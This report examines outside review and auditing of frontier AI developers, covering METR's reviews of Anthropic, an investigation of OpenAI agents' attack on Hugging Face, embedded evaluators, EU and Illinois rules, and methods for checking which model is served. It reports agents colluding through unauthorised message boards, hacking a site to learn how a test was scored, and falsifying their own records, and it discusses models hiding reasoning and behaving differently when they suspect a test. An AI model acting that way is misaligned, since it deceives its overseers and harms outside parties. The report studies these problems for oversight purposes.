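Illinois auditors won't see a developer's internal evidence until 2028, but a few outsiders have already seen some at developers' invitation. Most of these arrangements are based on private contracts, and the developer can strongly influence a review's timing, scope and publication, as Brundage and colleagues note. Anthropic's terms have become much better for reviewers since 2025, while OpenAI's have been more mixed.

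### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. Sabotage here meant the model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

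METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR began the review on 20 August and published it almost ten weeks later. It read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

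METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide its abilities. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, which is reassuring, but one interview is a very small sample.

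A follow-up question from METR was more useful, because it led Anthropic to revise its report. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises such reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer, so this was probably an honest mistake that nobody inside the company had caught.

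METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed with part of its argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might pursue a bad goal, or recognise a test, without writing anything down, so Anthropic's tests could have missed the problem. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. The published review leaves out other objections because Anthropic dealt with them before publication. An earlier draft listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published version lists 12, three of them significant.

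METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to Anthropic, which had final say over publication but made no changes. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. But it could comment publicly on what Anthropic had redacted from its own report, and it considered the redactions justified.

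METR twice reviewed the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, first in a version dated 11 February 2026 and then in a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

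METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic prepared changes, which METR took into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. According to that review, Anthropic's argument still relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see, including an internal survey of how employees use the models. METR hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so readers had less help in judging the omissions than in 2025.

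In each case, METR examined an argument that Anthropic had written. It didn't set out to check whether employees had followed the company's safety framework, the way a compliance auditor would. It came closest in 2025, when it asked whether anyone had blown the whistle. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though it does accept free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits, but METR still can't do the work unless companies keep inviting it.

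### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The joint report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

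#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Most were about the agents, including how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added a question about whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

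The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. For that visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts recording what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The extra visits led them to revise and expand the report significantly. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to draw their conclusions from about a fifth of the transcripts.

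They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. To check whether OpenAI had given them enough data, they tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. A compliance auditor could use the same method if they suspected that a developer had shared only favorable records.

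#### What they concluded

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the investigators thought the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they had identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

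In answer to OpenAI's additional question, the investigators concluded that the test had contributed. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked widely for ways to cheat.

#### What they couldn't check

The agents had researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though the ones the investigators found were all small and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting or rewriting records afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out. They had no transcripts from the later period when agents had wide access to OpenAI's systems.

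The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators' agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, later wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

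#### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

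The investigators admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission shows that reviewers can have a reason to be less candid even when they take no fee.

#### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers several matters that the investigators had agreed not to examine, including why the safeguards failed and how to prevent another attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes warning signs that OpenAI had seen weeks before the breach and evidence that training may have unintentionally contributed to it. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.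 One critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR quoted a good deal of it.

The two reports don't openly contradict each other. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's report is right, because METR didn't see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. The outside reviewers checked what the agents had done, but readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to learn what OpenAI had done wrong.

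Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Pursuing this was out of scope, and their account appears only in a footnote. The question of a wider pattern turned out to be important when California's complaint later pointed to one, counting more than 80 incidents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted investigations to cover the causes of misbehaviour in training, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR saw shorter investigations as a way to give the public basic facts sooner, and the six days at OpenAI were useful for that purpose.

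### Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute

Other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards. As an example, METR links to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute is part of the British government and tests advanced models, sometimes before release.

The state runs these tests, but they are voluntary for developers because the institute relies on agreements with them and has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. Public funding makes the institute less dependent on developers than a private firm that needs their fees. But a developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating, whereas a developer that refused to give the EU's AI Office access to a model would risk a fine.

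### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. The idea resembles Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside developers, except that the company would choose the team.

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe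 all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator raised doubts about independence. The company picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

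Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced later in October, comes much closer to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A year earlier, METR had needed Anthropic's clearance to publish its review and had interviewed one employee. Now Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

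METR's assignment covers Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so METR's staff could in principle notice that an Anthropic team had run a safety test late. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to every evaluator. It is creating three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says newer evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. That is understandable, but it means the company under review decides when a reviewer has earned the right to publish freely.

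### OpenAI's version

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Evaluators depend on such conversations to learn what the documents leave out.

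On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
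| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview, such as that a team skipped a test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

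NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he notes that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

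That last gap matters most for a comparison with audits. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had interpreted its framework consistently, and none of these four assessments would resolve that question. The terms may improve, since OpenAI describes the assessments as a first phase and Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

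### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord, as quoted by CNBC, encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A compliance auditor would satisfy this wording, and so, apparently, would a team that only tests models. CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund the outside reviewers, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

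OpenAI has provided the clearest follow-up so far. It says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If so, a signatory can meet its commitments without letting anyone check whether it follows its own rules.

### How far the voluntary route can go

Voluntary reviews have given outsiders deep access much sooner than any law. METR was reading unredacted material at Anthropic more than two years before the Illinois audit duty begins. Developers can also change the terms within days if a reviewer finds a gap, as OpenAI did when it invited the Hugging Face investigators back.

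Developers may also be more open with researchers they trust than with officials who could punish them. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while California's Attorney General complains that answers to his subpoenas were redacted. The comparison isn't exact, because he asked about many more incidents. But a company facing a lawsuit has reason to let its lawyers decide what to release.

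The reviews also led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4 and to revise later reports that METR had reviewed. These reviews are better evidence for outside scrutiny of frontier AI than analogies with factories or online platforms, because the reviewers examined the same kind of company that Illinois will require to hire auditors.

The weaknesses of these reviews come from the company's control over them. The company's choice of reviewer has probably done the least harm so far, since METR has criticised Anthropic in public and Anthropic has since given METR more access. Narrow scope has done more harm. OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI's November programme does not cover compliance with its framework.

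The company can also end the arrangement. Anthropic has already dropped its commitment to pause, and no law would stop it from taking back METR's laptops. Reviewers know this, which is partly why the Hugging Face investigators worried about discouraging future invitations. Developers can also choose never to invite a review, including those that most need one.

The developer won't be able to leave compliance out of the Illinois auditor's scope, but the auditor will have no explicit right to interview staff. METR's staff at Anthropic can talk to the people who ran the tests, but only as long as Anthropic lets them stay.

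## What documents and audits can each show about a deployed model

The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois Act, SB 315, divide the checking between developers and outsiders in nearly opposite ways.

| | The Code | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers that sign it | Large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| Outside testing of the model | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Not prescribed |
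| Check on whether the developer followed its framework | The developer's own, at least once a year | An independent auditor's, once a year |
| Are the developer's statements true? | Outside testers can contradict what it claims about the model, but not what it claims about its conduct | The auditor can compare its statements with its records |
| Did it follow its own rules? | The developer answers | The auditor answers |
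| Are the rules good enough? | The developer answers first, and the AI Office can disagree | Nobody has to answer |
| What officials receive automatically | The full model report | A redacted audit report |

SB 315 mentions outside testing, but the Illinois General Assembly kept California's approach, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside testers. The auditor therefore can't object if a developer writes that it rarely uses them and then uses none.

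Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code and will probably have to comply with the Illinois law too, so the Code and the law could each cover some of what the other leaves out. An Illinois auditor could reasonably ask for the model report that a developer sent to Brussels and compare it with the shorter version on the developer's website. Neither text requires the outside testers and the auditor to share their findings, even though some claims need evidence from both.

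### One claim, checked five ways

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented Illinois developers, has also signed the Code. It releases a model on 1 March 2028 and states on its website that "the safeguard against help with biological weapons is active for all users". The safeguard is a filter, a second, smaller AI model that reads every request and answer and blocks those that would help somebody grow or spread a dangerous pathogen. Customers reach the main model through Alder's chat app, a direct connection for businesses, and two cloud companies.

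On 10 May, an engineer turns the filter off for one vaccine company, whose researchers had complained that it blocked legitimate work. The engineer plans to turn it back on a week later but forgets. The claim on Alder's website is now false, although nobody at Alder meant to deceive anyone.

The model report would describe how the filter is supposed to work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires Alder to describe in it all the model's safeguards, their limitations, and how they differ between versions of the model. To support the words "for all users", Alder would also need to list every route by which customers reach the model, with the filter's setting on each. Even a perfect list would show only the settings on 1 March. Alder must update the report if a change seriously undermines its case for safety, but it can do so only after someone notices the change.

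An **external evaluation** could show whether the filter works. The testers would need to send dangerous requests through the routes that customers use, preferably from ordinary accounts that Alder can't recognise. They would also need a version of the model without the filter, to measure how much the filter blocks. But the testers can't log in as the vaccine company, so they could test every week in May and find the filter working even if it was off for that company.

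A **yearly compliance audit** would have a better chance of finding the exception. The auditor would need each customer's current filter setting, the log of changes, and the approvals that Alder's rules require for turning the filter off. If Alder has 2,000 business customers and the auditor checks 100 at random, there is a 5% chance that the vaccine company is among them. A simple search of all 2,000 settings would find the exception, provided Alder's records are complete. By the time of the audit, though, the filter might have been off for months. The auditor also wouldn't learn whether the filter stops a skilled attacker, because SB 315 doesn't require anyone to test this.

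An **embedded evaluator** could find the exception within days, but would need a live view of the settings, an alert whenever one changes, and permission to ask the engineer why. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see customer data, and a company could argue that one customer's filter setting counts as customer data. The evaluator would also have to be looking at filters, and a team sent to study sabotage might not be.

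A **regulator** could combine records with its own testing. The European Commission can demand access to anything that Alder's employees can reach. Its experts could find the vaccine company's setting, send dangerous requests through the same route and check the responses. Officials would need a reason to examine Alder's filters, and their access would end with the evaluation.

The words "for all users" make the claim hard to prove by testing. Someone who can only send questions will probably never find the exception, though it could take only minutes to find in the complete list of settings. But the list wouldn't show whether the filter works well.

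### What each kind of access reveals

Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester with only a customer's access may not know whether a refusal came from the model or the filter. If the model refuses nearly all of these requests by itself, the filter could be off without changing the test results. The missing filter would matter once someone found a phrasing that the model accepted.

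A tester who can switch the filter on and off can separate the model's behavior from the filter's effect. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe lets the tester do this. It also gives access to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and its logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its next word. Logits can show that the model was close to giving a dangerous answer when it refused.

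Testers who have the model's weights can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals and then test its knowledge, which gives a rough upper limit on the harm it could do if every safeguard failed. They can study the model's internal calculations for signs that it is performing below its ability.

But an auditor could study Alder's weights without learning about the vaccine company, because the filter and its settings aren't in the weights. The auditor would also need logs, incident reports, records of decisions and conversations with staff. More technical access therefore doesn't always give better evidence. Access to the model's internals is most useful for checking claims about what the model can do, while claims about what the company does with the model depend more on the company's records.

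### When the tested model isn't the one people use

People use a model together with its system prompt, filters, tools and settings. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes after which an auditor's conclusions no longer describe the version people use. A developer might relax a filter's threshold, replace the filter, give the model a new tool or send some users to another version at busy times. If Alder connected its model to a database of laboratory methods, the model could become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

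Outsiders can sometimes tell that a deployed model is receiving added text without being able to read it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for the date through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers. He counted the tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The question used 12 tokens on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7. The surplus on Grok stayed the same whatever he asked, so somebody was almost certainly adding the same long text to every request. Parikh couldn't read the text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. An evaluator who tested Grok 4.7 without that text would have tested something slightly different from what OpenRouter's customers got.

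Providers can run the same weights with different settings. Among 15 providers of the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parikh found 11 where the model reasoned before nearly every answer, three where it never did, and one where it did so about 38% of the time. A test of dangerous knowledge could easily give different scores across these providers, because models often solve harder problems when they reason first.

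The Code deals with some of this. Its definition of a sound test includes evidence that the results hold outside the test environment, which a company can provide by documenting how that environment differs from real use. A company may also have to update its model report after giving a model new tools or further training. In Illinois, a developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

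### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read records of conversations and coding sessions, some from safety tests and some from real users, and judged which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

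A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, provides some evidence on whether behaviour changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. If suspicion caused the difference, tests would make this model look safer than it is. But the model may have suspected a test mainly when the danger was obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid. *SayDo* doesn't claim a systematic effect. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway.

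*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of evaluation awareness the researchers measured. That seems right, since a model that can label a transcript as a test may still never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

For Alder's claim, this problem matters more for the model's own refusals than for the filter. The filter is a separate program that checks text against a description of what is dangerous, so it should normally treat testers like any other user. Alder itself might treat evaluators differently if its staff knew which accounts were theirs. Having evaluators use ordinary accounts would protect against that, as would the Code's rule that companies may not store or analyse evaluators' tests without permission.

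### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose evaluators send Alder's model 3,000 dangerous requests and the filter blocks all of them. The filter may still fail sometimes, because a filter that rarely fails could block all 3,000 by chance.

If a filter fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it blocks one request is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it blocks *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 requests, that chance is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. A filter with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to block them all. If all 3,000 requests are blocked, the evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

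| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many dangerous requests arrive. If Alder received 50,000 a year, a filter that only just met this limit would let about 50 through. Alder can't determine from the mathematics how many would be too many.

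The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the evaluators wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them 100 times, the filter might treat all the versions of a question alike. They would then have closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

A more serious limit is that the result applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers keep trying different requests until one works, then reuse it. The filter might miss every request written in a rare language or split across several conversations. If none of the 3,000 tests included such requests, the results would show no failures, but an attacker who knew about the gap would succeed every time. Evaluators therefore also need time for open-ended attacks, even though these don't produce a neat failure rate.

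The figure doesn't cover other customers' settings either. All 3,000 requests could come from accounts with the filter on, and adding another 30,000 from such accounts wouldn't show the evaluators how the model responds to the vaccine company.

### How quickly a finding ages

Anthropic's models in 2026 show how quickly a yearly audit's findings might become outdated. In February, the company wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5, and in November *SayDo* included results for Claude Fable 5.2. A February audit of the safeguards on Opus 4.6 would not have directly covered either later model, and the next yearly audit would still have been months away.

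Research ages just as fast. Li and colleagues published their findings in September, and the newest Anthropic model in them was Opus 4.6.

Audit findings go out of date at different rates. If an auditor establishes that Alder's head of safety can stop a launch, that will probably still be true in six months. A finding about how well the model resists attack may hold until the next version, and a finding that the filter is on for every customer may be out of date the same day. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest checking each item as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings continuously.

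They also want each conclusion to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or lose status until someone checked again. For example, an auditor could write that Alder's filter was on for all 2,000 business customers on 31 December 2028, for a named version of the model. That is much narrower than "the safeguard is active for all users", but a reader can tell when to stop relying on it.

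There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. Developers would spend much of their time renewing certificates if every small edit to a system prompt cancelled one, but if only a new model cancelled one, Alder could weaken its filter and keep its certificate. SB 315 requires only the yearly audit, so Alder's auditor could add an expiry condition to its report but wouldn't have to.

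### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mainly on what the auditor could see and how much it had to rely on the company's own claims. The table applies them to Alder's filter.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | What could still escape it | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
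|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, filters on and off, a few internal documents | The filter blocks the dangerous requests in standard tests | Gaps between Alder's documents and what its staff do | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | The filter was on in the sampled cases, and staff followed the release rules | Exceptions outside the sample, and careful fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
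| AAL-3, high | Several years; model internals, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | The filter is on everywhere, and the auditor would soon notice a change | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The same, even if Alder were trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

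A level describes the auditor's confidence and not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that Alder's safeguards are terrible.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for current laws. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. An AAL-2 auditor would typically report that it had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules for a particular model. This audit would have a good chance of catching Alder's late nerve-agent test. It might miss the vaccine company, because at this level the auditor assumes that the cases it sampled are typical of the rest.

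The two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, remain largely plans. Their dates in the table assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections and is meant for agreements between rival governments, such as the United States and China, that would each expect the other to cheat. An Illinois auditor deciding whether a test was late probably doesn't need that much certainty.

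METR's placement at Anthropic suggests that AAL-2 access is now possible, at least at a company that wants to give it. The placement falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access, because METR's team can't see the model's architecture.

The Illinois audit doesn't match any single level of the scale. The auditor may see logs and decision records that belong to AAL-2, but the Act doesn't mention the model tests that even an AAL-1 audit includes. A careful auditor could therefore learn a lot about how Alder decides to turn filters on and off without seeing a filter block a request. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For an audit to meet either recommendation, Alder would have to agree to more testing than Illinois explicitly requires.

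### Checking which model answered

Even a thorough audit does not show whether users are getting the model the auditor examined. Researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one.

#### Clues in the answers

The simplest methods for identifying a deployed model use only its answers. Parikh asks for one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a sound", because models tend to repeat their own unusual choices. With 40 answers, he could pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. He then checked 96 services that offered open models, at a total cost of $7.20. The answers from 92 of them matched the model the service claimed to offer. One service that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4.

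An auditor could adapt this method to Alder by recording the model's answers during the audit, then asking the same questions later from an ordinary account. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this general kind in AAL-2. But a match shows only that the served model resembles the audited one more than the alternatives. Two services can differ slightly and still match, and Alder could weaken its filter without changing how the model answers "Name a sound".

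Providers can also make substitution harder to spot by swapping models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. Using 200 requests, it detected providers that had replaced 10% of their answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. But under ordinary user settings, it never detected a provider that took 10% of its answers from one copy of the previous release of the same model, and it rarely did so when the share was 25%. An auditor of Alder would want to detect substitution of an older release with weaker safeguards.

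*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several such methods against providers that mix models at random or try to evade benchmarks. It also discusses secure hardware as a possible way to get stronger proof.

#### Replaying the answer

Someone who has a trusted copy of the model can check the deployed one much more strictly. *DiFR* (2025) describes sending the deployed model a request with randomness turned off, running the same request on the trusted copy and comparing the answers token by token. Small differences between computers can change a few tokens, but a different model would diverge more often. Anyone can do this today for models whose weights are public.

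Ordinary customers of a closed model can't run a replay, since they have neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt. An auditor could if Alder let it use a sealed copy, and the European Commission could demand the access it needs. Replay might therefore be the most practical way to check whether the version on sale is the one that was audited. It needs no new hardware, and the auditor could repeat it at any time.

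A related method compares traces of the model's internal calculations, which the provider sends along with each answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could produce the answer some other way, feed it through the correct model afterwards and send the matching traces. The traces would prove that the provider has the correct model, but not that the model wrote the answer.

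#### Secure hardware and mathematical proof

Some chips have a sealed area that can produce a signed statement of which program is running inside it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running an audit's tests in such an area and publishing the signed results. Users would receive a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model that passed the audit. This would largely solve the problem of companies serving a different model after an audit, as long as the hardware was secure.

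The technology exists, but it hasn't reached the products people use. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates it as "near-term" and notes that Google sells secure computing of this kind but doesn't make it available to customers who use Gemini through Vertex AI. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that secure hardware only moves trust from the AI company to the chip maker. Secure hardware also ties the check to particular chips, which would exclude Google's and Amazon's own chips.

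Song proposes replacing that trust with mathematical proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, settings and hidden system prompt that doesn't reveal them. It can then attach a proof to an answer, showing that it has a calculation that matches the commitment and produces that answer, without revealing anything secret. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second.

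Making the proof is much slower. In November 2025, such methods needed hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a mid-sized model, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Song cuts the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation, but a proof for a very small open model still took seven and a half minutes. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. Stricter settings would catch more replacements but require more work. Song is a single researcher who has tried the system only on open models, so it is too early to expect it in an audit of a frontier developer.

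These proofs alone also wouldn't settle Alder's claim. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover separate programs that check a model's answers, such as Alder's filter, unless the provider makes a commitment for them too. The vaccine company could receive a valid proof with every answer, showing that it had reached the model the auditor approved, while the filter was still off.

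## What each approach costs and what it gives companies reason to do

Better evidence about a deployed model costs more to collect, but the fees are small compared with a large developer's revenue. The larger burdens are probably the time the work takes from the developer's safety staff and, when outsiders test a model before release, the delay.

### What documentation costs

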